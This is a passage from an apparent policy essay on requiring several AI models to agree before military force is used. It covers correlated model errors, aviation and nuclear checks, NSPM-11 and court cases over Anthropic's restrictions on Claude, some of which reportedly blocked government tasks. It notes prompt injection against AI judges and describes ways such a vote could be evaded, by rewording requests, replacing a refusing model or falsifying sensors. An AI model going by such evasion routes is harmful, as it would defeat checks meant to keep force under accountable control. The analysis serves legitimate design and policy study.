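By a standard formula, *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. The three models, with a correlation of 0.56, were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*, a limit that also follows from the analysis in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). At the same correlation, even a thousand models would provide less information than two independent ones.

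To apply this to the missile example, suppose the three models act like a single model in 56% of cases and independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56.

| | One model | All three must agree | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats approved, independent errors | 95% | 85.7% | 99.3% |
| Real threats approved, shared errors | 95% | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| Harmless objects approved, independent errors | 2% | 0.0008% | 0.12% |
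| Harmless objects approved, shared errors | 2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Shared errors make agreement more common and less informative. Faced with a real threat, the three models now give the same answer 94% of the time instead of 86%. But when firing requires a unanimous yes, they approve fire at harmless objects 1,400 times as often as independent models would. If one approaching object in 1,000 is a real threat, a unanimous yes from independent models would be right 99% of the time. With shared errors, it would be right only 7.5% of the time, not much better than the 4.5% for a yes from one model.

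This calculation is crude, and the correlation comes from comparing written answers, not from recognising missiles. If models with the same correlation erred mostly in pairs instead of all together, a unanimity rule could wrongly pass as few as 0.3% of harmless objects, which is still more than 300 times the figure for independent models. Errors in pairs are bad for a two-of-three rule, because two wrong models outvote the right one. On a second set of questions, about safety, Hossain and colleagues' three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority answer was right only 68% of the time.

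Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main test, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

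Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same test was 5.8 independent votes, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than the models' do. If that also holds for decisions about force, several officers would be a better check than several equally accurate models. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most of those people didn't choose.

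*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models against an answer key based on law. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that the errors of different kinds of model were independent enough for committee voting to work. It also reports that committees can make AI judges more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. That would be useful in a weapon, since an enemy has a strong incentive to plant misleading evidence.

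Choosing different kinds of model seems to reduce shared errors more than choosing different suppliers. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as leading models from one company. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If one of the three models in the missile example recognised 66% of threats instead of 95%, all three would approve fire at about 60% of threats instead of 85.7%.

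A military could test for shared errors before relying on a vote. A few thousand realistic cases would probably expose a false-alarm rate of 1%. Confirming a rate of 0.0008%, or eight in a million, would take millions of cases, and an enemy could still present something that none of them covered. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, concludes more generally that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Testing can therefore show that a vote adds little protection, but it can't prove that the vote is as reliable as it would be if the models' errors were independent.

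### Why flight computers can vote

Spacecraft and airliners have used voting computers for decades, at speeds no crew could match. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch, re-entry and landing, four of them received the same data, made the same calculations and sent the same commands to the engines and control surfaces. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (1976) reports that the system had to recover from a failure in less than a second during those phases.

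The computers synchronised with one another before they read their inputs and sent their outputs. Each added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others, which compared it with their own. Part of the voting was mechanical, with four channels, one for each computer, pushing on the same actuator so that the sound ones could overcome a faulty one. This kept a wrong command from doing harm, so the computers had time to identify the faulty computer and report it to the crew.

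This worked because all four computers ran the same program on the same data, so a difference in their outputs meant something had broken. But if the program had contained a mistake, all four would have produced the same wrong output, and the vote would not have revealed it. Models from different companies, by contrast, may disagree even when none of them is broken.

Later aircraft did not need such close synchronisation. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, explains that the Boeing 777 has three of everything its flight controls depend on, including computers, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. A Boeing patent by Jackson (1996), *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter*, covers a way to select commands from three flight computers that don't run in step. Small differences between such computers are tolerable because a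 command such as a rudder angle is a number, and a voter can take the middle one of three, whereas there is no middle value between firing and holding fire.

Giving AI models the same data at the same moment would remove one cause of disagreement that isn't a fault in any model, but their vote would then not check the data itself, as with the report from USS Vincennes. Using separate sensors would help check the data, but the models would disagree more often when one sensor detects less than another.

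Engineers also decide in advance what happens when the computers disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each compare the outputs of two different programs. On the Airbus A310, if the outputs of the programs controlling the wing flaps differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree.

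A red signal is safe because a stopped train can wait while someone finds the fault. A ship with a supersonic missile 18 seconds away has no such safe default, because people may die if it holds fire or if it fires at the wrong object. An order to send armed drones into a capital city is closer to the railway case, because the drones can usually stay on the ground while people find out why the models disagree.

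## Which pressures on human approval would also act on agreement among models

No military appears to require several AI models to agree before it uses force. Any forecast of how such a rule would fare is therefore an inference from what happened to human approval and from measurements of models on other tasks.

### Familiar pressures, applied to models

| Pressure | Weight on models compared with people | Basis |
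|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Much less for recognising a missile, possibly more for judging an order | Measured running times |
| Number of targets | Less through delay, more through disagreement if the vote must be unanimous | Measured running times and calculation |
| Lost links | Less if the models are aboard the weapon, otherwise about the same | Inference |
| A rival's speed | Less in combat, perhaps as much in politics | Inference |
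| Staffing cost | Much less | Inference |
| Confidence after quiet years | Less on the vote itself, as much on the decision to keep it | Inference, partly from Patriot |

People are often too slow for missile defence. Small vision models are fast enough, but language models would be too slow if they had to judge a whole order. Officials also use speed as a general slogan, though. Vincent reports that in October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The remark was about speeding up the counter-drone programme, not the time taken over each shot. Someone who disliked a vote of models could call it bureaucracy no matter how quickly the models answered.

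Saturation would put pressure on a concurrence rule, as it does on human approval, but commanders would complain about refusals instead of delay. An operator who needs 5 seconds per approval can deal with 12 targets a minute. A vision model that needs 20 milliseconds can examine 3,000, and a ship can run more copies by carrying more computers. But the chance that the models wrongly refuse at least one shot grows with the number of targets. If the models have the accuracy assumed earlier and their errors are independent, a two-of-three rule would approve firing at all 20 missiles in an attack 86% of the time, and a unanimity rule only 5% of the time.

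Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, but it wouldn't cut the drone off from models on board, and a drone could carry three small ones. However, whoever maintains the drone would have access to them. Models that small could confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but probably couldn't judge whether the army should be attacking vehicles in that city. Larger models in a data centre could make that judgement, but jamming would cut them off as easily as it cuts off a pilot, so the military would need their agreement before launch.

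A rival who drops human approval might save 5 or 15 seconds per decision. One who drops a vote of fast models might save a tenth of a second, the time a drone flying at 30 metres a second takes to travel 3 metres. That could decide a duel between drones at close range, but not much else. The political argument for dropping the vote may still be as strong as the one for dropping human approval, because a government that can't inspect its rival's software can suspect that the rival has fewer checks. Competition also shortens the time for testing before a weapon enters service. Hegseth's AI strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their release, and a military would need longer to test three models together than to test one.

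The cost of operators is a reason to want autonomy even when there is time for human approval. If one person can supervise 50 drones only because the drones don't need approval, requiring it means training more people. Having models vote would add computers instead of crew, so budget officials would have less reason to resist it. But the saving might also lead a military to present the vote as a replacement for human approval, and so remove the soldiers whose ability to refuse orders is the older protection against a coup.

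The ten-thousandth vote would also get the same computation as the first, whereas Hawley concluded that Patriot crews could not stay alert through long quiet periods. But officials would decide whether to keep requiring the vote, and after years of unanimous approval they might think it redundant, much as the Army came to trust automatic fire after the 1991 war. A rule against coups is especially likely to seem redundant, because if it works by discouraging attempts, there will be no record of the attempts it prevented.

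### Pressures that come with a vote

Wrongful refusals would probably turn commanders against the rule more than delay would. Suppose commanders make 1,000 legitimate requests a year, the models wrongly refuse 1% of them, and someone attempts an illegitimate use of force once in 50 years. Over those 50 years, commanders would see 500 wrongful refusals and at most one that justified the rule. These numbers are invented, but even with large changes to them, wrongful refusals would still outnumber justified ones. Commanders would reasonably treat almost any refusal as a fault, and after a wrongful refusal led to deaths, they would ask for a smaller required majority or the power to override the models.

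Bringing in separate vendors is also slow. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials could vet three companies at once, but they would also have to test the models as a group. If each of the three companies released four updates a year, the group would change once a month on average.

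NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, might reduce this cost. It criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors more quickly. But a military that buys three models so that it can switch between them needs only one of them to work, while a unanimity rule would require all three to work.

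Engineers could weaken the vote while trying to improve it. They would naturally collect the cases on which the models disagreed, decide on the right answers and train all the models to give them. Disagreements would become rarer, which would look like progress, but the models might also learn the same blind spots from the shared answers. If this raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.56 to 0.8, the three models would provide as much information as 1.15 independent ones, down from 1.4.

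A commander could also reword a request until the models agreed. Suppose an unlawful order had a 1.1% chance of unanimous approval, the figure calculated earlier for harmless objects when the models share errors. If each new wording gave another independent chance, the probability of at least one approval in 100 attempts would be 67%. A concurrence rule would therefore need a limit on repeated requests and a record of refusals that the commander could not erase.

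### The objection to an outside veto

In NSPM-11, President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The policy leaves unclear whether the government could also approve a company's power to prevent use. If it could, a contract could give a vendor's model a vote on the use of force. Otherwise, the Pentagon would violate the policy by agreeing to let a vendor keep the power to lock a weapon.

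The clause addresses a reasonable concern, since a company that could switch off a weapon in wartime might be hacked or coerced into doing so. But the memorandum goes beyond securing the software by directing agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions may last no more than a year, and agency heads must report them to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, interprets the termination requirement as a direction to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

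The memorandum also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with external regulators, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum drops the previous administration's several layers of review before deployment and treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of a series of gates. A rule requiring models to agree before force is used would be such a gate, so it would fit awkwardly with this approach.

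In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials objected to a much weaker limit. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued, among other things, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

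Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court recorded that the limits existed only in the contract. Once its models were inside a national security system, Anthropic had no access to them, could not enforce its limits technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

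On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Lin had described one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

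Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The objection is fair against refusals that surprise a commander during an operation. It is weaker against a vote that the military has chosen, tested and practised with, because commanders would know when to expect it and what to do if it failed.

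The appeals ruling could still make a concurrence rule easier to dismantle. The majority held that a supply-chain risk requires no bad motive, and it took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. In a dissent quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson warned that this covers any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported Anthropic in court and has an interest in a narrow definition. But if Henderson is right, a defense secretary who inherited a concurrence rule could designate a vendor a supply-chain risk because its model repeatedly voted against using force. The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive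 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Giving vendors a veto violates the government's policy, but the government could avoid this by running copies of their models on its own computers, out of the vendors' reach. NSPM-11 would seem to allow that, since any refusal would then come from software the government controls. But officials who control the software can also replace a model that refuses, so its vote would do little to restrain the executive. The remaining option is for another public body, such as a court or the legislature, to control some of the votes. That would address Hegseth's complaint about companies but not Trump's claim that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief.

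### Nuclear checks that have survived

For decades, the United States has required more than one person to act at several points in a nuclear launch, even though a president warned of an attack might have ten minutes or less to decide on a response. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs the same action from a second centre. These steps take trained crews a minute or two.

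According to published accounts, the Minuteman system normally requires launch commands from more than one centre. A command from only one starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels the command. The designers feared that an attack might destroy every centre but one, so for that case they replaced required agreement with a veto. A rule requiring AI models to agree would face pressure for the same change if some of the models stopped answering.

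Coded locks had a more uneven history. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons kept with allied forces in Europe. A weapon with such a lock cannot detonate until someone enters a code that its guards do not normally have. Many officers feared that the codes wouldn't arrive in a war. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for those missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. Missile submarines, the hardest forces to reach by radio, were the last to get locks that needed a code from outside, in the 1990s.

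These checks survived partly because one mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, so few people resent the precautions, and partly because a lock is harder to ignore than a written rule. The rarity of nuclear use may have helped most. Nobody has fired a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the checks have never blocked a shot that a commander needed, and no grieving families demand their removal. Rarity would also protect a rule that models must agree before a government sends armed drones into its own cities, but not a rule that they must agree to each shot at a drone.

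Nuclear checks also serve the leader who gives the orders. Launch officers verify that an order is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise, and no other official has a legal veto over the president. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force removed him. Bills to require Congress's approval before a nuclear first strike have repeatedly failed. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that a state will keep a slow check on subordinates, but not that a leader will accept one on his own decisions.

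American policy on AI in nuclear command has the same limit. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal funding for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions. A new administration can replace a posture review, and a statement of policy does not cut off funding, so the promise still depends largely on governments wanting to keep it.

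### Circuit breakers in fast markets

Stock markets have kept a check that works at machine speed. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Trading in all American stocks now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. A much shorter pause can also help. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a futures exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover.

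A circuit breaker stops trading automatically, so no one has to decide quickly. It stops every trader at once, so none loses to a rival by waiting. As Scharre points out, battlefields have no such breakers. But a government has authority over all its own forces, and if it required every unit at home to stop at the same limits, no loyal unit would lose an advantage to another by stopping.

Circuit breakers have failed too. The American market-wide breakers did not trip during the flash crash of 2010 because prices hadn't fallen far enough, and regulators later lowered the thresholds. China introduced a breaker with thresholds of 5% and 7% on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later, after it had tripped on two days. Critics thought traders had hurried to sell before the next halt. China's breaker interrupted ordinary business at once, while the American one rarely trips. This fits the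 nuclear record, in which a check is easier to keep if it rarely interferes with normal operations.

### Designs that leave time for a vote

Models could vote on the mode, area and duration of automatic fire instead of on each shot. A captain might ask for four hours of automatic fire within 40 km of the ship, at objects flying faster than 250 m/s and lower than 100 m. The models would have minutes to compare the request with flight schedules, the ship's orders and the law. If they agreed, the gun could fire without another vote until the four hours ended, and would then return to manual. Agreement would mean little if the captain's limits were very wide, and the same is true of the limits that the ICRC wants people to set in advance.

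A military could reduce the number of votes further by requiring agreement only to widen existing limits. Any one person on watch could narrow the limits or stop the firing. If 50 requests to widen limits replaced 1,000 votes on single engagements each year, a 1% rate of wrongful refusal would block one legitimate request every two years, instead of ten a year. Commanders could still stretch the limits in small steps. Ten successive increases of 20% would make an area more than six times as large, so the models would have to compare each request with the original limits as well as the current ones. A law would also have to set the starting limits. If these excluded armed operations in the country's own cities, using force there would require a vote to widen them.

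An exception for incoming missiles would need tighter terms than the one in Directive 3000.09, which leaves "time-critical" undefined. It could cover only uncrewed objects in flight that are due to hit a defended place within a stated number of seconds. A supersonic missile that leaves 18 seconds for approval would qualify under a 30-second limit, but a slower one that leaves 76 seconds would not unless it arrived with many others. Interceptors that cannot hit anything on the ground would make the exception safer, but few weapons are so specialised. Phalanx can fire at boats and helicopters, and an interceptor drone might be able to dive on a car. If only a software setting restricts such a weapon to missiles, the safety of the exception depends on how well access to that setting is controlled.

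The weapon must also be physically unable to fire without the votes, whereas the Iranian launcher crew could fire without the order it was supposed to wait for. One way to do this is secret sharing, which cryptographers have used since 1979. A designer can split a firing code among three computers so that any two parts are enough to rebuild it, while one part alone reveals nothing about the code. Each computer would release its part only if its model voted yes. But the people who run a computer can read the part stored on it, whatever its model votes. The parts protect against a coup only if separate institutions guard the computers and nobody keeps a spare copy of the whole code.

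Such a lock would be easier to build into a new force than to add to an existing one, whose weapons and habits would have to change. Vincent reports that the memo setting deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command. That pace leaves little time to design a lock.

### Whether seizing power turns on seconds

A missile may leave seconds for a decision, but a seizure of power usually takes hours or days. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, and parliament voted to end it at about 1 am. In that time, even an AI model that took four minutes to answer could have considered more than 30 requests in a row. By South Korean accounts, lawmakers had more time to assemble because officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul held up the helicopters carrying special forces. The need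 for speed in missile defence is therefore no reason to let drones surround a parliament without agreement among models.

But a government resisting a coup may also need force, and it may have less time than the plotters, who chose when to begin. If every model had to agree, plotters who had corrupted one could stop the government's drones from protecting the parliament.

The most serious objection to an emergency exception is that a ruler can declare the emergency. Yoon justified martial law as a defence against "anti-state forces". Hitler's government suspended basic rights by decree the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and the decree remained in force until 1945. A ruler with a missile-defence exception could claim that drones were about to attack the capital, order automatic fire over the city and then describe protesters' vehicles as launch sites. Even without such a crisis,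 the Pentagon has already extended one exception for urgent defence to cases that need not be urgent.

Courts might not stop such a claim quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". That case was about procurement, and judges might respond differently to soldiers in the streets. But Yoon's attempt was over before morning, and the appeals court took more than five months to reach its final ruling.

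An exception would be harder to stretch if it depended on measurements instead of a declaration. A sensor can detect whether something is approaching at 850 m/s, regardless of what a ruler declares. The ruler could still order engineers to falsify the sensor data or remove the lock, but that would take time and require the cooperation of people who might refuse, as some South Korean commanders did.
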